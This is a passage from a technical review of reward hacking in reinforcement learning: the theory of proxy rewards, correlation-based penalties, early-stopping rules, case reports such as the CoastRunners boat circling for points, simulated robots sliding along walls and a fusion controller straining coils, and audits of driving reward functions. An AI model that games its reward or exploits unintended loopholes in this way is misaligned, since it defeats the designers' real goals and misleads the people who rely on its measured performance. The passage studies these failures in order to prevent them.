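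The proof that unhackable proxies exist for finite lists of policies uses the same idea. If the designer gradually changes the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking, they must first tie. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this isn't enough. If A and C are the only policies, a tie between them makes the reward constant, so no useful simplification exists. The corrected theorem requires policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line, which holds for A, B and C.

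Simplifying a reward by intuition is still risky. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes. The time-only proxy breaks this rule, because one near-miss outweighs the two minutes that route B saves.

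A finite list of policies also gives less protection against reward hacking than it seems to. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has only four deterministic policies. For each ordering that a reward function can produce, they found only one pair of policies that a simplification could tie without tying all four. A robot that can randomise is no longer choosing from a finite list. If it takes A and B equally often, its true return is −14, and its return under the proxy that subtracts 4 per near-miss is −11. Route C returns −12 under both, so the proxy that was safe for three fixed routes is now hackable, because it ranks the mixture above C while the true reward ranks it below.

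### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". With a penalty of 3 per near-miss, the proxy returns are −10 for A, −11 for B and −12 for C. The proxy is hackable because it ranks B above C, yet a robot that maximises the proxy takes route A, as the designer wants. The definition also counts cases in which a behaviour has a low proxy return and a high true return, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find that behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

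It also doesn't account for how much a wrong ranking can reduce the true return. Suppose the robot can mix the three routes in any proportions. With a penalty of 9 per near-miss, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can lower the true return by at most 0.29 points. Without the penalty, the loss can reach 8 points. Both proxies are hackable, but only the second should worry the designer much.

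Skalse and colleagues considered every pair of policies because nobody can reliably predict which ones training will pass through. They mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. Such surprises are a good reason to want a guarantee that covers unexpected behaviour, but the theorem shows that almost no proxy has one, so it can't help a designer choose between two imperfect proxies.

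One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a closely related problem, in which the reward is right but the simulator's dynamics are wrong. It first proves that the impossibility result still holds. If the policy set contains an open set, any simulator that doesn't give the true ranking of all policies must reverse the order of some pair, unless all policies have the same return in the simulator or all have the same return in reality. It then bounds the size of the reversals when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator assigns at most 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. At γ = 0.9, where returns run from 0 to 10, one policy can't beat another by more than 0.83 points in the simulator and also lose to it by more than 0.83 in reality. At γ = 0.99, where returns run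 up to 100, the limit is about 50, which excludes very little. The bound is tight in the worst case, though reversals in a typical simulator may be much smaller. For a robot with a distant goal, a small error in the simulator could therefore matter as much as an error in the reward.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by imagining some ordinary range of behaviour and picking a measure that tracks success within it. Their definition therefore needs a reference policy, such as a human driver or an existing planner. A proxy qualifies if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the two reward functions may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised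 for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Suppose the building already has a planner that takes route A on 50% of trips, C on 49% and B on 1%, and treat the choice of route as a single action. The time-only proxy then has a correlation of 0.62 with the true objective. The planner's average true return is −11.06. A robot that always takes B to maximise the proxy gets −18, so this is reward hacking by the new definition too. A robot that used a mixture of routes with a true return of −11 would not be hacking, because it would do slightly better than the planner.

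Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true return:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. Each state and action has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to it divided by the reference policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. Always taking A gives 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and always taking B gives 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does something the reference policy never did.

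The true reward is unknown, so Laidlaw and colleagues recommend maximising the part of the right-hand side that a designer can estimate, which is the proxy return minus a penalty of λ·√χ², with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²). In the example, λ is 0.81. Always taking A gains 0.96 in proxy return and has a penalty of 0.81, for a net gain of 0.15. Always taking B gains 2.96 but has a penalty of 8.11, for a net loss of 5.15.

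The best policy under the penalised objective takes A on about 95.5% of trips and B on 4.5%. Its true return is −10.36, which is better than the planner's −11.06 because it never takes the slow route C. But near-misses are more than four times as frequent. The bound applies to the average true return, not to each quantity the designer cares about. A designer who wants no increase in near-misses therefore needs a separate constraint.

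The penalty applies to visits rather than actions because small changes in action can add up. A robot that steers slightly further left than its reference policy at every step chooses almost the same actions but ends up in a different part of the building. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalties based only on differences in action probabilities can't in general guarantee an improvement in the true return.

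### Tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulation. In one environment, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks the true reward well in normal driving. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars learned to block motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The other tasks included setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to simulated patients and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. The table shows the median true return over five training runs (higher is better). Both penalties shown use χ².

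| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, while adding the penalty on visits did better. The improvement was large for insulin but small for the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions and training on the true reward did far better. The results somewhat overstate the method's practical benefit, because they show the penalty strength that gave the best true return, and a designer who can't measure the true return can't choose the strength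 that way.

Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true return, but no policy makes the lower bound positive. In these cases, the penalty prevents reward hacking but doesn't guarantee any improvement. This may happen often with a robot that has a poor reference policy, especially if the old planner never took the best route.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty is similar, but the bound is tighter. For a robot that always takes A, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.27 to 0.33 points, although the actual gain is 1.06. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in the same kinds of environment. They also found that the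 earlier policies still sometimes visited states that the reference policy never did. The network that estimates the visit ratios was undertrained, and training it longer reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues left trajectories with unvisited states out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately, although a proxy is least trustworthy on these trajectories. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

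Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking and proves that its repaired proxy isn't hackable under that definition. The guarantee is again relative to the reference policy, so it can be weak if that policy is poor.

### Why true performance can rise and then fall

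In training, the true return often improves for a while and then gets worse as the proxy return keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for this pattern, which the results above don't explain. The paper treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Together, all the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training on it moves the policy roughly along the path that increases that reward fastest.

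Inside the solid, the path runs straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. With each further turn, the proxy return rises less steeply and the true return becomes more likely to fall.

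Plotting the three routes by minutes and near-misses gives a rough picture of this. A robot that takes each route a third of the time averages 10 minutes and 0.33 near-misses, for a true return of −13.3. The steepest way to save time on this plot is to replace C with A, which raises the true return to −12.7. With C gone, the only way to save more time is to replace A with B, which lowers the true return to −18. The real space has an axis for every state and action, so the actual path could differ.

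Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds, a cliff-edge task, branching trees and randomly generated environments, using pairs of random reward functions separated by various angles. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in engineering. The experiments do show that the pattern can occur without a special environment or an unusually bad proxy.

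How far the true return falls may depend on how the proxy's errors are distributed. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), stronger optimisation of the proxy becomes useless, and then harmful, as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed proxy. It gives conditions under which the outcome is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results. This agent is far more capable than any office robot, but limiting its capability follows the same logic as stopping training early.

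### Stopping before the fall

Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from their geometric analysis. The designer must supply an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Each stage of training yields a gain in proxy return and moves the policy some distance in the space of visit counts. Training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate.

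If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its steepest rate. A true reward at an angle θ from the proxy may be as much as φ + θ from the path. The true reward can fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ is less than sin θ. Training therefore stops when the proxy's rate of increase drops below a fraction sin θ of its steepest rate. That fraction is 50% when θ is 30 degrees and 17% when θ is 10 degrees.

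In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true return, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment, and was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. On the flat map of the three routes, the rule stops the robot when it takes A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Its true return is then −12.7, whereas always taking A would give −10. The rule is therefore most useful where a fall in the true return would be much worse than a missed improvement.

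Using the method on a real robot would be difficult. Estimating visit counts from trial runs is slow and noisy when there are many states, and the guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, so the designer must know something about what the proxy leaves out. The angle also depends on the environment's dynamics, so an estimate made in one building may be wrong in another.

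## Case reports: machines that followed the reward and missed the point

The theorems show that almost any proxy reward ranks some behaviours wrongly, but they don't identify which mistakes trained machines make. Case reports record some of those mistakes, and the useful reports also explain why the unwanted behaviour scored higher than the intended one.

### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race.

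The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after being knocked over. It learned to drive in a large circle, timed so that it reached each target just as it came back. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. Circling was the better strategy under the reward as written, as it was for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, so the agent had not failed to learn.

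DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That fits the mathematics, although the targets were part of the game's own scoring, and OpenAI did not add them as a hint. The game's designers could trust human players to want to win anyway. The course layout also mattered, since the agent probably would not have learned to circle without the lagoon. A designer who had tested the same reward on a course without one might have seen nothing wrong with it.

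Someone had to watch the boat to notice the problem, because its score didn't reveal it. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that the last approach could also fail, because an agent that had learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in settings where it is dangerous. The post doesn't report testing any of these remedies on the boat.

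### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which virtual robots learn to find their way through 3D scans of real buildings. When a robot drove into a wall, early versions of Habitat let it slide along the surface instead of stopping it. Many simulators do the same, because the behaviour comes from video games, where it gives human players smooth control.

A typical reward for such robots shows why they would exploit this. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) uses a reward of 10 points for success, plus 1 point for each metre by which a step shortens the remaining route, minus 0.01 per step. Suppose a robot pushes diagonally into a wall and slides 0.2 metres closer to its goal. It earns 0.19 on that step, whereas a robot that stops on contact loses 0.01. With sliding on, the robot doesn't have to steer around corners.

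In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine navigation models and scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles into the Habitat simulator. They then ran the same 405 trials in the simulated room and on a small wheeled robot in the real one. In simulation, eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Habitat also overstated the models' efficiency. It measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one.

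Turning sliding off in the simulated tests raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844. Kadian and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the highest correlation for these nine models in this one room, so the figure would probably be lower elsewhere.

They write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results were less severe. They scored each model by its success rate, marked down for detours. On the real robot, the three models trained with sliding scored between 0.58 and 0.64, while the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. The six had also trained with random errors in their movements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The harm from training with sliding was clearer in simulated homes and offices full of furniture, where turning sliding off cut the scores of the models trained with it by 42% to 47%,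 and those of the others by 13% to 38%.

Later projects also turned sliding off, including *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), the second of which also counted an episode as failed after 40 collisions. But Habitat still allowed sliding by default, and in 2025 Monaci and colleagues found that a couple of published navigation projects had left it on. One of these had reported results close to the best in the field. Its agent reached 83.6% of its goals when they trained and tested it with sliding, but only 31.7% when they did both without sliding.

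Monaci and colleagues also found that an agent trained with sliding reached 54.6% of its goals when tested without it. Further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%, twice the success rate of an agent that had never slid. They suggest that an untrained agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck, so it rarely gets close enough to a goal to learn what one looks like. If they are right, it is reasonable to allow sliding early in training, even though it is a poor way to test a robot.

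### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and sorts the cases of reward hacking by where the flaw lies. In some, such as the boat race, the agent follows the intended rules of its environment, but the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment allows something the designers thought impossible or forgot to forbid. Wall sliding belongs in this second group. The distinction is useful in practice because a flawed reward usually needs new terms or weights, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an extra constraint.

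Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that had no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers repaired both the environment and the reward by fencing the playground and adding a penalty for leaving it. Wall sliding is similar, since a large enough collision penalty would also have discouraged it.

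The most worrying of their control cases happened on real hardware. A neural network learned to control the magnetic coils that confine plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again in case something broke. No engineer would have used those coils that way, so nobody had thought to forbid it. The researchers could have added a penalty for strain, but they instead removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

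*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) used a similar fix to get a simulated robot to roll after changes to the reward had failed. The robot hopped towards the goal like a frog when the reward put a heavy weight on facing the goal, and rocked in place when it put a heavy weight on spinning. It rolled properly only after the experimenters locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, so that its limbs formed a rough wheel. As Skalse and colleagues' theory implies, a reward that fails with one set of possible behaviours can work with a smaller set.

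### A humanoid that drifted

Few case reports include both a derivation of the failure and a measured repair. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) includes both for several failures of one simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall and trained in four stages on a single laptop.

The humanoid received commands for its velocity and a reward for following them:

r = exp(−e²/σ²)

Here e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity, and σ, which was 0.5 metres per second, sets how quickly the reward falls off. The reward is 1 for perfect tracking and drops towards 0 as the error grows. Engineers like this form because it is smooth and bounded. When the command is to stand still, e is the speed v at which the robot drifts. At 0.2 metres per second, or 12 metres a minute, the reward is still 0.85. Bora's robot crept forward whenever it was told to stand.

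A reward of 0.85 is less than 1, so the shape of the reward alone doesn't explain the drift. The robot must also gain something by moving. Bora suggests that balancing may be easier while taking small steps forward than while standing still. Suppose this adds av to the reward at a drift speed of v metres per second. The tracking reward loses about v²/σ² at low speeds, and this loss shrinks faster than the gain as v approaches zero. At a low enough speed the gain is always larger, however small a is. More generally, any smooth reward is flat at its peak, so a small enough deviation from the peak loses almost no reward.

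A linear cost, λ·|v|, does discourage even small drift, because it rises at a constant rate from zero. At v = 0, the total reward changes by a − λ for each metre per second of drift, so any small drift lowers the reward if λ is larger than a. The table shows this for a = 1, an illustrative value, and λ = 1.5, the weight that Bora used.

| Drift (m/s) | Tracking reward | With the gain from moving | With the linear cost as well |
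|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

In this example, adding the linear cost lowers the best speed from about 0.13 metres per second to zero. Bora applied the cost only when the command was zero, and measured a remaining drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. The proof guarantees only that standing still is better than moving very slowly, so a benefit that grew steeply at higher speeds could still outweigh the cost.

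Making the reward narrower helps less. *FT-WBC* uses the same formula with σ = 0.25, which cuts the tracking reward at 0.2 metres per second to 0.53. In the example above, the best speed would fall to about 0.03 metres per second, but not to zero.

The curve is also nearly flat far from its peak, which may cause the opposite failure. At σ = 0.5 and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, a robot earns 0.02 for standing still and only 0.08 for walking at 0.2 metres per second, so its first attempts to move add little reward. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a legged robot trained with an exponential tracking reward stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams and never crossed them. The paper attributes this to the risk of falling, and the weak reward for slow progress probably made the risk less worth taking. The robot's designers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band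 around the command.

### A joint that the reward left out

For training on rough terrain, Bora removed a penalty on twisting at the waist because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns differently. The humanoid then held its waist at the 45-degree limit on every step.

A reward with no term for a joint's angle can still depend on that angle. The angle of the waist affects balance, speed and effort, which the reward does measure. If twisting further always increases the reward a little, and nothing opposes it, the best angle is the mechanical limit. A penalty of μ·q², where q is the angle in radians, rises more steeply as the twist increases, and the joint settles where a little more twist would add as much penalty as benefit. With μ = 1 and a benefit of 0.5 points per radian, that is 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The waist doesn't return to zero, because the slope of the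 penalty is zero there.

The training log showed no sign of a problem. The twisted policy had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, while the corrected policy had an average reward of 25.7 and fell in 5.3%. The two rewards aren't strictly comparable, since the correction changed the reward function. The difference in fall rates is harder to dismiss, and the twisted waist may have made the robot steadier. The twisted policy was worse only because a humanoid should normally face the way it walks, which neither the reward nor the log measured. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) recommends measuring plenty of behaviour that is not in the reward function. A plot of the joint angles would have exposed this fault at once.

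In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist, which is zero half the time, and a reward for matching it. The average error was about 4 degrees. Bora concludes that every joint the policy controls should appear in the reward. That goes against the textbook advice to reward only outcomes, unless the designer cares about posture for its own sake.

### A leg lift that passed its test

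Bora also tried to teach the robot to stand on one leg by copying a hand-written motion. Training began with a small version of the movement and enlarged it whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. The target movement grew at every check, and the logged error stayed at 0.06 to 0.07 radians. But the robot kept both feet on the floor, and the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees.

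The miss barely raised the average error because the average covered ten joints and the whole motion. An error of 59 degrees is 1.03 radians. If one joint in ten is wrong by that much 30% of the time, it adds only 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the average. If the other errors average 0.03 radians, the hip could be wrong by more than a full turn and still pass. Also requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the floor is unlikely to fall.

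Bora proposes testing the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, and checking directly that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton for part of the movement and reaches a minimum height. Bora also recommends counting how often a test holds training back. The test in this case never did, so it gave no information about whether the robot had learned the skill.

The underlying fault was in the motion. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot, so any robot that copied the pose would topple over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a real leg lift. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees and feeding the corrected motion directly to the joints kept the foot off the floor throughout, even before the policy had learned anything.

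Bora is partly right to argue that tests, logged statistics and reference motions are proxies, as rewards are, and can go wrong in the same way. The drift and the twisted waist are reward hacking, but the leg lift is closer to a measurement error. The averaged test stopped Bora from noticing that the robot was keeping its feet down, but didn't cause the behaviour.

### Rare accidents or the usual result?

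Bora's argument about flat peaks applies to any smooth reward on any robot, so it shows where else to look for this failure. The measured drift and the weight of 1.5 apply only to this simulated humanoid, which was trained from a single random starting point.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. They may well be right, but 26 stories chosen because they are surprising can't establish it, since nobody counted the training runs that went as planned. Choosing stories for surprise also distorts which failures people hear about. A robot that habitually stops slightly short of a doorway makes a poor anecdote, although such faults may be more common than dramatic ones.

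Stories also change as people repeat them. Dharna and colleagues set out to check the accuracy of their accounts, yet they describe CoastRunners as an Atari game from a standard research collection. OpenAI's post says the experiments used Universe, OpenAI's own software. The error is harmless here, but it is a reason to check the original report before drawing conclusions from the details.

Routine records would be better evidence than case reports of how often these failures happen. Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers keep a "Reward Report" for each deployed system, stating what it optimises and why, and update it as they observe the system's behaviour. If designers also kept these reports for systems that ran without incident, researchers could compare the number of failures with the number of systems.

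## Audits of published rewards and studies of the people who write them

Auditors choose their sample before they know what is wrong with it, unlike people who collect striking failures. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and added some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

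Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, rule for ending an episode and time-step length, so readers of the other nine could not reliably work out what behaviour the reward favoured.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to the rewards. Most require only the written reward and some arithmetic, not a trained agent. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

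| Check | Example of a failure | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A bonus for driving in the middle of the lane | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Wrong order of preference | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Driving earns more than parking even if crashes are very frequent | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loophole | The car circles to collect a progress bonus again and again | No blatant case, one subtle one |
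| Missing outcome | No term for passengers' comfort, so the car brakes and accelerates hard | No count |
| Redundant outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for the same dent | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until one algorithm behaves well | All 8 groups of authors who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

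The second check is the easiest to apply. Knox illustrates it in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and loses 1, for a total of 3. A parked car earns 0. Everyone would rather the car had stayed parked, so the reward is wrong, and this can be found without training an agent. One such pair proves that a flaw exists but doesn't measure how much harm it would do, although a strong preference between the two outcomes suggests that the harm could be large.

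The fourth check does need a trained agent. The designer takes a drive in which the agent did something undesirable, imagines the same drive without that behavior, and compares the two returns. If the worse drive has the higher return, the agent has probably found a loophole. Knox and colleagues suggest that they saw no blatant loopholes because designers who tune reward functions by trial and error notice and remove them. Subtle loopholes would remain and limit performance without causing obviously bad driving.

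Redundant terms are sometimes awkward to remove. In the dent example, the designer can't simply delete the collision penalty, which also covers injuries, or the repair bill, which also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then dropping the repairs part.

### Hints that penalise good driving

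The shaping terms in the 13 papers included rewards for passing other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and leaving the middle of the lane. One reward function also penalised having the turn signal on. Each of these terms encourages behaviour that is often part of good driving but is wrong in some ordinary situation.

One of the audited rewards subtracts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. If a lorry in the next lane begins to weave, the car could move one lane further away. On these two terms alone, moving over raises the return only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 2.5 percentage points. The threshold is somewhat lower once later rewards are counted, because a crash ends the episode, but a careful driver would move over for a much smaller reduction in risk.

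Another reward penalises distance from a planned path. A car that moves one metre off the path to give a cyclist more room loses 0.25 every tenth of a second, the same as for driving 10 km/h below the desired speed. If it moves more than two metres off the path, the episode ends. The designers presumably did not intend to discourage giving cyclists room. They wanted the car to learn to stay on the road, and distance from the path gave it feedback at every step.

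Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight of the 13 papers that used shaping. None separated the hints from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only one discussed the drawbacks. In that paper, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game and reported that it stuck to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line (the subtle loophole in the table).

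Terms in the true objective can also discourage good driving. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages accelerating, even out of the path of another car. Knox and colleagues argue that if the designer has weighted fuel correctly, avoiding a collision will easily outweigh the fuel used, and the designer would accept any trade the agent makes between fuel and safety. No weight makes a lane-change penalty correct in this sense, because nobody is worse off merely because a car changed lanes.

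That last point depends on what people want, and some passengers may dislike frequent lane changes. What counts as a hint is therefore a judgement call, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They did not count two borderline papers among the 13. One rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which is a hint in some US states and a legal duty in others. The other penalised distance from the lane centre, but only in a module whose only task was to stay in its assigned lane. Four papers clearly had no shaping. A stricter or looser reader might classify a few papers differently, but shaping would probably remain the usual practice in the sample.

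### Reviews of 2024 and 2025

Later reviews found similar problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the publications they reviewed had no comfort term. Two others penalised hard braking, which a car sometimes needs to avoid a crash. Many progress terms rewarded speed or distance in any direction, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination. None of the rewards adapted to context, and target speeds often came from the speed limit regardless of traffic or weather.

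Abouelazm and colleagues also object that most of the rewards just add up their terms, which they say gives safety no priority over progress. This is overstated, because the sizes of the terms act as weights. One of the sums they cite subtracts 0.1 per time step and at least 500 for a collision, so a crash is at least as bad as 5,000 steps of delay. Choosing those sizes is the harder problem, because designers have no principled way to compare a jolt with a minute's delay.

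Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed at least seven papers that were also in the earlier audit, so the two sets of findings are only partly independent. They found no framework for validating a reward other than the eight checks, which they consider difficult to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

The reviews differ on what to do about shaping. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, warn that combining a reward for staying near the lane centre with safety rewards can leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely. But they consider shaping effective in practice and would keep using it, while watching for side effects, until there is a better method. They also describe a recent system, CaRL, that mainly rewards completing the route and handles infractions by ending the episode or multiplying the reward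 by a penalty factor. It scaled better than training on many added reward terms, which suggests that some of the usual shaping terms may be unnecessary.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. It lists sparse rewards, the usual reason for adding hints to the reward, among the field's persistent challenges.

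### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error, training an agent on a draft reward and changing the reward until the agent behaved well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had also worked this way.

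Knox and colleagues accept this process for tuning hints, or when the agent's behaviour teaches designers something about what they want. They worry that designers also adjust the statement of the task itself until one algorithm does well on it. The final reward may then suit little beyond that algorithm and that length of training. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the designer has tuned the reward for one of them.

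Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted to one learning set-up if it performs better than another reward in that set-up but worse across a wider range of set-ups. A set-up includes the algorithm, its settings and the environment.

They tested for overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between some cells. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

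A reward for this task consists of four numbers, which apply, in order, when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true objective is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues built candidates from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded those that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents on each candidate with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns. They scored the agents by the true objective, summed over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward had to produce good behaviour quickly to score well.

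Then they changed one setting, trained the agents again, and compared the two rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs that kept their order, ignoring ties.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
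|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
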